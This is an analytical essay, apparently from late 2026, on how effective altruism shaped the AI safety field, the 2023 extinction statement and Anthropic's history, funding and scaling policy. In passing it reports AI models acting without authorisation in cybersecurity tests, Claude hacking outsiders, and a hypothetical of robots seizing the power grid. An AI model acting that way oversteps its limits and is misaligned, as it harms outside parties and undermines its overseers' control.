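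Despite these faults, the surveys are useful because of their timing. Most of the influences recorded in 2020 dated from 2015 to 2018, and most of those recorded in 2023 came before ChatGPT had much effect on careers. These respondents entered the field when it offered few jobs and little prestige. It is easier to believe that a student group changed someone's mind in 2017 than in 2024, when AI was often in the news.

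### Would they have come anyway?

The career stories Bergal collected suggest the programmes changed the direction of some careers and only sped up others. Nanda might well have become a trader otherwise. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier than she would have. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster.

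Bergal acknowledges that she chose these people herself. Several work for Coefficient Giving or for groups it supports, so they have reason to think well of the system that trained them. But not all of them claim that it transformed their lives, which makes their accounts more believable.

Kaufman's case shows why the question is hard to answer, since both progress in AI and the Harvard group influenced him. He had thought since he was young that superintelligence would be frightening, but he didn't expect it in his lifetime. Better language models made the problem seem urgent, and through the Harvard group he made friends who were planning careers in AI safety. Without the group, he thinks he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do".

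Recruitment changed after 2022. Bergal writes that many people used to discover AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often encounter it directly. 80,000 Hours has made AI its main focus. For newcomers who didn't come through effective altruism, the movement's money probably matters more than its philosophy. A student who became worried about AI after using ChatGPT, for example, may learn about alignment from a BlueDot course, get a place at MATS and find a mentor at a research group that Coefficient Giving funds.

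### A study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied recruitment as outsiders in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). The paper begins with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and then goes to work on large language models at a technology company. Wu took a similar path.

The study is an interpretive analysis of how the community develops and spreads its ideas, and does not measure the community's effects. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "epistemic culture" for the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They examine four places where they think AI safety's culture forms: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in all four.

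MATS fellows gain research skills, but they also learn which questions experienced researchers in the community consider important. They publish on a forum those researchers read, and may then get a job with one of them. Senior people in any science pass on their assumptions this way, but critics worry more about it in AI safety because so many of the field's students, mentors and funders belong to the same few circles.

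Ahmed and colleagues also show how quickly money could enlarge the community. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund supported many of its organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund collapsed that November with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, but the community survived, helped by money from Open Philanthropy. Its survival suggests that it did not depend entirely on its richest donor.

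The study gives weaker evidence about influence in companies and universities. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members who take jobs in industry, academia and policy will keep shaping the debate about AI. That is plausible, but these members may not make the decisions where they work. Two seats on OpenAI's board, for example, did not get the Superalignment team its promised computing power. To show influence on a company, researchers would need to compare its choices before and after such people arrived, or with those of a similar company that hired none.

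Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further and cites the study for the claim that this culture "drives much of today's research and policymaking". The study can't establish that, because it only describes four parts of a community. Most AI research is not about safety, and policymakers also listen to companies, civil rights groups and their own security agencies.

The study also treats effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk as overlapping groups that have merged into one community. This is a fair description of the field by 2024, but it means the study can't be used to separate what MacAskill's movement achieved from what Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have achieved without it. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey has the same problem, because its questions referred to "EA/EA-adjacent ideas".

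### How many people there are

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety researchers. In 2022, *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* put the field at about 400 full-time workers, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other roles, such as policy. In 2025, the same author estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other roles. More than half of the growth was outside technical research, and alignment is only part of the technical work.

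The author listed about 120 organisations for the 2025 estimate and guessed the size of each from its website, LinkedIn and published work. Readers soon found one group listed twice, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. People who spend only part of their time on safety are easy to miss, and probably include many academics.

Estimates for earlier years are even rougher. The 2025 calculation assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so it counted DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers from its founding. This gave an estimate of about 50 people in the field in 2015. A reader who was involved at the time guessed there were at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

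MATS had trained 446 fellows before the summer of 2026. If 80% of them work in AI safety or security, that is about 350 people, equal to nearly a third of the field's 2025 headcount. The comparison is loose because the dates differ and MATS may define the field more broadly. Some of the fellows were already working on AI safety when they joined MATS.

The field grew more slowly than the companies building AI. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. Many more people were working on safety by then, but there were probably fewer of them for each person building AI.

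## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Effective altruists had been giving the same warning for years, but the release of ChatGPT six months earlier may have persuaded more people than they had.

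### From ChatGPT to the statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on the most powerful models for six months, but no company did. Elon Musk and Bengio signed early, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that few of the signatories worked at the leading AI companies.

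At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google. That month Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei discussed regulation with President Biden, and Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". The one-sentence statement came out two weeks after his testimony.

ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' forecasts more than their priorities. In AI Impacts' surveys, support for giving safety research more priority barely changed between the summer before ChatGPT's release and a year later. Lovely reports in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* that over the same year, the median respondent's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The later survey covered more conferences, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

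Even Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, became less dismissive. He told Will Heaven of MIT Technology Review that rapid progress had led scientists to "rethink the risks", though he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. (Low (2023) reposted Heaven's article as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*.)

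### How the Center for AI Safety gathered the names

The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit with just over a dozen employees. Dan Hendrycks founded it after finishing a computer science doctorate at Berkeley.

The signatories declared in a single 22-word sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks told Roose that he had avoided listing 30 possible remedies because that would dilute the message. People who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or what to do about it, could still sign. He also chose "extinction" over "existential risk", which he thought people could interpret in too many ways.

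The centre first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. The statement then circulated at the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. Musk also helped persuade AI leaders to sign, according to VentureBeat. The centre checked signatures by email or through personal contact.

More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out, and the number later passed 500. Besides the three company heads, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Ilya Sutskever, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Microsoft executives. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and AI professors at Chinese universities also signed. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, and LeCun, who ran its AI research, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous".

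Many of the signatories were already worried before 2023. Altman had written about the risk in 2015, and Russell had reached his view by 2013. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. The statement therefore made the number of worried experts appear to grow faster than it had.

Effective altruists' money mattered a great deal to the centre. Open Philanthropy gave it three grants in the seven months before the statement:

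- $5,160,000 in November 2022 for general support (Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022))
- $1,433,000 in February 2023, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023))
- $4,025,729 in April 2023 for general support (Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023))

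These add up to $10.6 million. VentureBeat reported that summer that the centre got over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy. In October, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended a final "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to cover about a year of running costs.

Hendrycks denies ever having been an effective altruist and argues that AI safety can stand apart from the movement. But he has said that he became interested in AI safety through the movement's career advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, and the movement's main AI funder provided most of his own organisation's funding.

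A one-sentence statement is easy to write, and someone else could have circulated one. The Future of Life Institute had just shown that it could attract thousands of signatures. But company heads would not accept the pause it had asked for, and Hendrycks found wording they were willing to sign.

### What changed Hinton's mind

Long before ChatGPT, Hinton doubted that people could control advanced AI. In 2015 he and Nick Bostrom spoke at a conference at the Royal Society in London, and a New Yorker reporter overheard them talking afterwards (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015). Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

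When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton said it was "like asking if a child can control his parents", and that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted much of Bostrom's argument, but he expected the problem to arrive decades later and carried on with his work.

Geoffrey Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan. In 2023 he said, "I have suddenly switched my views," explaining that he now thought AI systems were very close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it (Fortune, 2023).

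In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that ChatGPT changed the public's view, but that his own changed when he realised digital intelligence had a large advantage over biological intelligence. Identical copies of a neural network can learn from different data and then share what they learned by copying their connection strengths, whereas people have to share knowledge by talking. Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, passing on one gigabyte would take six and a half years of non-stop talking, while a fast office network can move it in about eight seconds.

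This argument does not depend on a theory of alignment. It explains why machines might overtake people, but not why they would then do harm. To explain the harm, Hinton has used an example similar to Bostrom's, in which robots reroute the power grid to get more electricity for themselves. He may have got the idea from Bostrom or someone Bostrom influenced, but a scientist could easily think of it independently.

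In the 2025 interview, Hinton admitted that he had been slow to see the danger and that others had recognised it 20 years earlier. That would be around 2005, when Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were already writing about it and effective altruism did not yet have a name. But Hinton considers Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster as extreme as LeCun's confidence that people will stay in control.

Newspapers reported that Hinton left Google to speak freely. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left because he was old and had used his departure to warn about AI. He focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed that one as science fiction.

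### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio heard the argument repeatedly for about ten years without changing course. David Krueger, one of his master's students in Montreal, was already very concerned about AI when they worked together. Bengio told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention", because the danger seemed far off and the benefits would come first.

Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, before its publication. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood the danger of misalignment intellectually but still thought AI research was on a good path. He supported rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons, and regarded existential risk as a problem for the distant future.

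When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes and found some. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He was especially struck that OpenAI had probably achieved this mostly with more computing power and more or better data, without a fundamentally new design. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

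Bengio signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He described the reasoning to Lovely as "one plus one equals two". Russell's book had started to convince him that the problem was hard, and ChatGPT convinced him that there might be little time to solve it.

He also thinks he looked away from the danger because it is more comfortable to believe that your life's work is good for humanity. He writes that he could no longer look away when he thought about his grandson, who was 20 months old.

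### What they owed to earlier work

Scott Alexander, defending effective altruism on Astral Codex Ten, credited the movement with founding AI safety and building it up until Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others endorsed it. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI professor at New York University, similarly told VentureBeat that effective altruism was "driving the whole thing around AGI and existential risk", but he considered this a distraction.

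Bostrom talked to Hinton in 2015 and Krueger worked with Bengio even earlier, but Hinton and Bengio carried on as before. Open Philanthropy had also funded research led by Bengio in 2017. The technology changed in 2023. Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour that "a marginal group" had foreseen the danger, while most AI researchers had not expected systems as capable as GPT-4 for another 10 or 20 years.

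There is better evidence that earlier work helped Bengio once he was worried. Russell's book gave him a clear account of the alignment problem, and Russell was running a centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to start. Bengio's 2023 essay thanks Krueger and uses an argument from Allan Dafoe, who had run a research programme at Bostrom's institute. Dafoe argues that caution in science means avoiding claims the evidence can't support, while caution in making decisions means preparing for dangers that nobody has proved. Bengio's example is from 1939, when Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilárd thought it conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions.

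But Russell had formed his view before he got the movement's money, and some of Bengio's fears don't depend on alignment theory. Bengio told Lovely that even if researchers learned to build safe AI, someone might deliberately build a machine with its own interests. He also worried about terrorists and other people misusing AI.

Hinton would almost certainly have spoken out in 2023 without effective altruism. Bengio probably would have too, although he might have taken longer to work out what was wrong and what research might help. Progress in AI explains their timing much better than advocacy does. The movement's clearest contribution was funding an organisation that could bring them together with company heads within weeks.

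### Did the company heads mean it?

Critics suspected that the companies had signed for commercial reasons. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, told Heaven that if you want people to think your work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it". Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suspected that the prospect of real regulation had pushed people to take a position. Talking about a future superintelligence might satisfy regulators without restricting what companies were selling at the time.

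Altman had a commercial interest in regulation. He supported government licences for the largest models, which an established company could probably obtain more easily than a start-up. Signing the statement also did not commit him to anything. The pause letter would have been a better test of whether AI companies were sincerely concerned, because a pause would have cost them money. Few of their employees signed it.

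But the charge of marketing doesn't explain why Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, before he had an AI company, or why rivals who also sold AI took the opposite position. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the debate "an absurd use of our time". Meta had its own reason to dislike the warning, because strict licensing might have stopped it from giving away its models.

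Bengio thought that the companies wanted to get very rich and that many of their leaders also took the danger seriously. He thought they were betting that they could build AI that was both safe and very powerful. Mixed motives seem most likely, and would explain why the same people signed the warning and kept racing to build more powerful AI.

The charge is much weaker against the professors. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio was questioning the value of his own life's work. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, raised a different objection that also applied to them. She said there was no more evidence of existential risk than in 1950, and that talking to a chatbot had made people more willing to believe in humanlike machines. Bengio's account is a partial answer, since he started by looking for ChatGPT's failures and was moved by its reasoning. But better reasoning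 is evidence that powerful AI may come sooner, not that it will escape control. Bengio answered the general complaint about evidence by pointing out that nobody can collect statistics on human extinction before it happens.

### What happened afterwards

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team five weeks after the statement. That July, Musk launched his AI company xAI, with Hendrycks as its safety adviser. According to TIME, Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, and his centre's newsletter had warned that a new company from Musk would increase competition and leave less time for safety. It is hard to credit the team or Hendrycks's appointment to the statement, because OpenAI's leaders and Musk had worried about AI for years, and ChatGPT had given every AI company more money and more reason to hire.

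In universities, Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind probably mattered more than the statement they signed. Colleagues could no longer dismiss the subject as one for people who didn't understand neural networks. In October 2023, their names came first on a paper warning that people might irreversibly lose control of AI. Bengio told Lovely that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. His guess is far below the share who expressed concern in AI Impacts' surveys, but answering a survey question takes much less thought than studying the problem.

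Hinton has kept to his warning, and in 2025 he often put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%, a figure he called a gut feeling. When Wright (2026) first interviewed him in 1983, Hinton was cheerful and championing an unfashionable idea. Wright later found him sombre, and he still saw a real prospect of extinction.

Bengio has become more hopeful. According to Fortune (2026), he said in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. He now believes there may be a technical solution, and runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. But he still thinks there is a danger, and told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

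The companies whose heads signed have continued to build more powerful models. Hendrycks told TIME in 2023 that he considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor.

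## Anthropic: founders, investors and the break with former allies

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has closer ties to effective altruism than any other leading AI company. People linked to the movement provided most of its early money and filled many of its first jobs, hoping it would build powerful AI more carefully than OpenAI. By November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, some of its former allies in AI safety considered it a danger.

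### The founders

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, started Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had personal conflicts. The founders also felt they had to hurry. Their research had shown that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, so the cost of catching up with OpenAI would keep rising.

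The Amodeis gave money to GiveWell in their twenties. Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as did his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to William MacAskill. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined the company in January 2025.

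Anthropic's leaders have played these ties down. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told Wired that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement wasn't a theme of the organisation. Daniela Amodei gave TIME a warmer answer in 2026, comparing herself to people whose views overlap with a political ideology but who have no political affiliation.

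The 2026 answer fits the evidence better. She and Karnofsky wrote on their 2017 wedding website that effective altruism excited them both, so she knew the movement well. But people can share a movement's ideas without joining it, and can drop a label they once liked. Anthropic's leaders also had a strong reason to distance themselves from the movement after one of the company's largest investors went to prison for fraud. The company's investors and staff are a better guide to its origins than its leaders' self-descriptions.

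### The first $704 million

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic said the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a charity with links to effective altruism.

In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million when the company had about 40 employees. About $500 million of that came from his companies. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of his senior colleagues, also took part, and Tallinn invested again.

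Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. Its administrators inherited roughly 8% of Anthropic and sold shares in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At a $1 trillion valuation, an 8% stake would be worth $80 billion, although FTX's percentage would have shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares.

Effective altruists and their allies therefore provided most of Anthropic's money before ChatGPT made investors eager to fund AI companies. The founders had helped build GPT-3 and would probably have found some money elsewhere. Schmidt had already invested, and Inflection AI, which DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman co-founded, raised $225 million in 2022. But without Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have started smaller and depended sooner on investors who cared mainly about profit. It came to depend on much larger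 companies anyway. Amazon has since committed up to $33 billion, about 47 times as much as the first two rounds raised.

### What the Financial Times counted

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that more than 60 Anthropic employees had ties to effective altruism. According to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, the newspaper counted only current and former employees who had signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10% of their income.

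A count of pledge signers misses anyone who agrees with the movement but hasn't signed, and it may include people who signed years ago and lost interest. Transformer guessed that dozens, if not hundreds, of Anthropic employees had taken the pledge. Sixty signers would be about 1% of the more than 5,000 people who worked there by November 2026. Signers would have mattered far more when the company had 40 employees, but the count doesn't show how many joined that early.

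Transformer found that in February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined, although Anthropic was much smaller than Google or Meta. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, so the company evidently considered the conference a good place to find staff.

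Senior people have also moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main AI funder. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes almost seven years of helping the funder decide how much to worry about misaligned AI, by researching whether powerful AI would come soon, develop fast, transform the economy and cause a catastrophe. He left to help design Claude's character and values, and the document that sets out how it should behave.

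### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Its founders also gave outsiders some power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose directors.

In early 2025 the trust had three members, all with links to effective altruism:

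- Zach Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

The trust did not fill the board with effective altruists. Its choices included Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, had left the board by then. The trust has since brought in people from outside the movement, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve (announced by Anthropic).

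According to *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), the trust can still delay or stop a model's release on safety grounds. But the founders kept majority control of the board when Anthropic listed its shares. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told The Verge that the trustees had no authority over daily decisions, and a former employee doubted that they had any meaningful power. OpenAI's directors had clear legal power in 2023 but could not prevent Altman's return after they fired him. Anthropic's trustees would probably face similar pressure from staff and shareholders if they blocked an important model.

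### Promises to stop

Anthropic's main attempt to influence its rivals was its responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards each requires, then tests its models as they improve. If a model could help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, for example, the company must protect the model against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to delay the release or stop training.

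In September 2023 Anthropic adopted the first responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The idea came from the evaluations team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and that team is now an independent organisation called METR. The policy's numbered safety levels are modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

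Christiano, who had recently joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, defended these policies that autumn. He argued that they made safeguards urgent and a pause more likely if the safeguards were late. He didn't think they could replace regulation, and he thought a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong disliked their name because it implied that a company could keep building more powerful models responsibly.

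Rivals soon published their own policies. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to do so.

Anthropic adopted the idea first, but that doesn't prove that the others copied it. METR was proposing it to the whole industry, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Even so, effective altruism has a good claim to some credit, because the evaluators who proposed the idea and the company that first adopted it both came largely from the movement's circles, and they acted before any law required it.

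### Dropping the promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the two main reasons the company gave.

Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It said that if it paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

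The other reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to underestimate its models. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could force the company to buy expensive safeguards or stop work, so staff had a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result as showing that the model was below that level.

Karnofsky led the work on the new policy and had spent about a year pushing for the change. Anthropic replaced the old commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of its own safety goals, and a promise to report regularly on the risks from its models. Karnofsky argued that these would lead to more useful safety work than rigid promises about dangers nobody yet understood well.

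Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was not persuaded. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned several commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

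The change came on the same day that the Pentagon threatened to push Claude out of government in a dispute over its military uses, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026). The threat is unlikely to have caused the change, because Karnofsky had been arguing for it long before then.

Anthropic has a serious point about incentives, since a company that punishes itself for finding danger may stop looking for it. But without the penalty, the company no longer has to pause after a bad test result. Outsiders now have to trust its judgement about whether a pause would help, which the original policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

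### Did Anthropic move its rivals?

Dario Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", meaning that if Anthropic shows a careful company can also succeed commercially, rivals will have to match its standards. The February decision counts against this theory. Rivals had written safety frameworks, but Anthropic had concluded that these companies might not stop when it did.

Later that year Anthropic, like OpenAI, took steps to pause training after its models acted without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were still working on more powerful models and that OpenAI had started training one on 28 August. Because each company was responding to its own incidents, the pauses are weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI.

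Amodei defended his record in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed decisions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's mission. They included:

- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research
- a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI laws
- a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders

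*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better, but regarded the computing deals as ordinary business. He listed choices that had lost the company money or influence: supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, blocking biological requests more aggressively than customers liked, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He argued that a company has much more influence on others if it is at the frontier.

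Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had required sacrifices. They are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about safety, because a company that only wanted a good reputation could have earned one with smaller sacrifices. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on at least one issue when it stopped supporting export controls on AI chips.

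### The charge that safety advocates started the race

Some critics accuse people worried about AI of creating the competition they feared. People with these worries helped fund DeepMind, then OpenAI as a safer rival to DeepMind, and then Anthropic as a safer rival to OpenAI. Each new company gave the existing ones another reason to hurry.

The work Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI is central to this charge. In January 2020 Kaplan, Dario Amodei and several colleagues published formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and internal connections. Every competitor could see from the formulas that spending more money would reliably produce better models.

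The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei also pressed OpenAI to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it needed a few dozen chips. Some of his colleagues wanted to increase model size more gradually. Two other future founders of Anthropic, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, were listed first and second on the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3.

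Amodei expected OpenAI to get ahead of less careful developers, keep GPT-3 private and use the lead to make it safe. But OpenAI began selling access to the model in June 2020, which interested researchers at Google, Meta and Chinese companies in building their own large models.

Some people at OpenAI also believed waiting would be dangerous. If researchers held back while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, someone could later use all that hardware at once, and AI would improve too suddenly for society to adapt. Building larger models earlier would spread the change over more years. Christiano thinks this effect was real and guesses that it did more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But large training runs also encourage chipmakers to expand production, so they create some of the spare hardware they are supposed to use up.

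### Would others have built it with less care?

Anthropic's defenders reply that powerful AI was coming anyway, so it is better to have careful people among those building it. They are at least partly right that it was coming anyway. Google invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and announced its own large chatbot, Meena, in January 2020. At OpenAI, neither Alec Radford, who had started the GPT series, nor Ilya Sutskever, who strongly believed in making models bigger, came to that work through effective altruism.

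But Google's executives did not commit to OpenAI's approach of scaling up language models until ChatGPT frightened them. According to Hao, they had turned down a proposal from Jeff Dean, their head of AI research, to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. Chinese companies also waited for proof that such models could make money. Without Amodei's team, someone would probably still have built something like GPT-3, but perhaps a few years later, and that delay would have been valuable if alignment researchers needed the time.

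The best evidence that Anthropic was more careful than its competitors is its decision in 2022 not to release the first version of Claude. It had trained the model by that spring but chose to use it for research, giving up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT that November.

Anthropic soon stopped holding back. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, and that this would require spending $1 billion over 18 months. Axios reported that by February 2026 other companies were trying to catch up with Claude.

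The reply also has a logical weakness, because nearly any company can use it. Altman made the same case against Google in 2015. Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly about OpenAI, and the company did so again in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause alone. The argument justifies starting another company only if the newcomer displaces a less careful one or changes how the others behave. Anthropic didn't displace OpenAI or Google, so its defence depends mostly on its influence over them.

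Effective altruists bear much more responsibility for Anthropic than for DeepMind or OpenAI. Without the movement's donors and recruits, Anthropic would probably have been smaller, founded later or less focused on safety, if it had existed at all. Their support also gave alignment researchers an employer that had a safety team before it had a product. Whether that justified adding another competitor depends on how useful their research turns out to be and how much time has been lost because of the competition.

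### The listing and the break

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. The company warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Before ringing the opening bell, Dario Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start.

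That day, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

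The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision on pausing. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories wanted AI to advance faster, so signing didn't imply agreement about what Anthropic should do.

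Its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, had once received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, so effective altruists' money had helped to build both Anthropic and one of the organisations now campaigning against it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had also advised Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Rivalry may have influenced some of the criticism, but it can't explain why Coxon and other former employees objected too.

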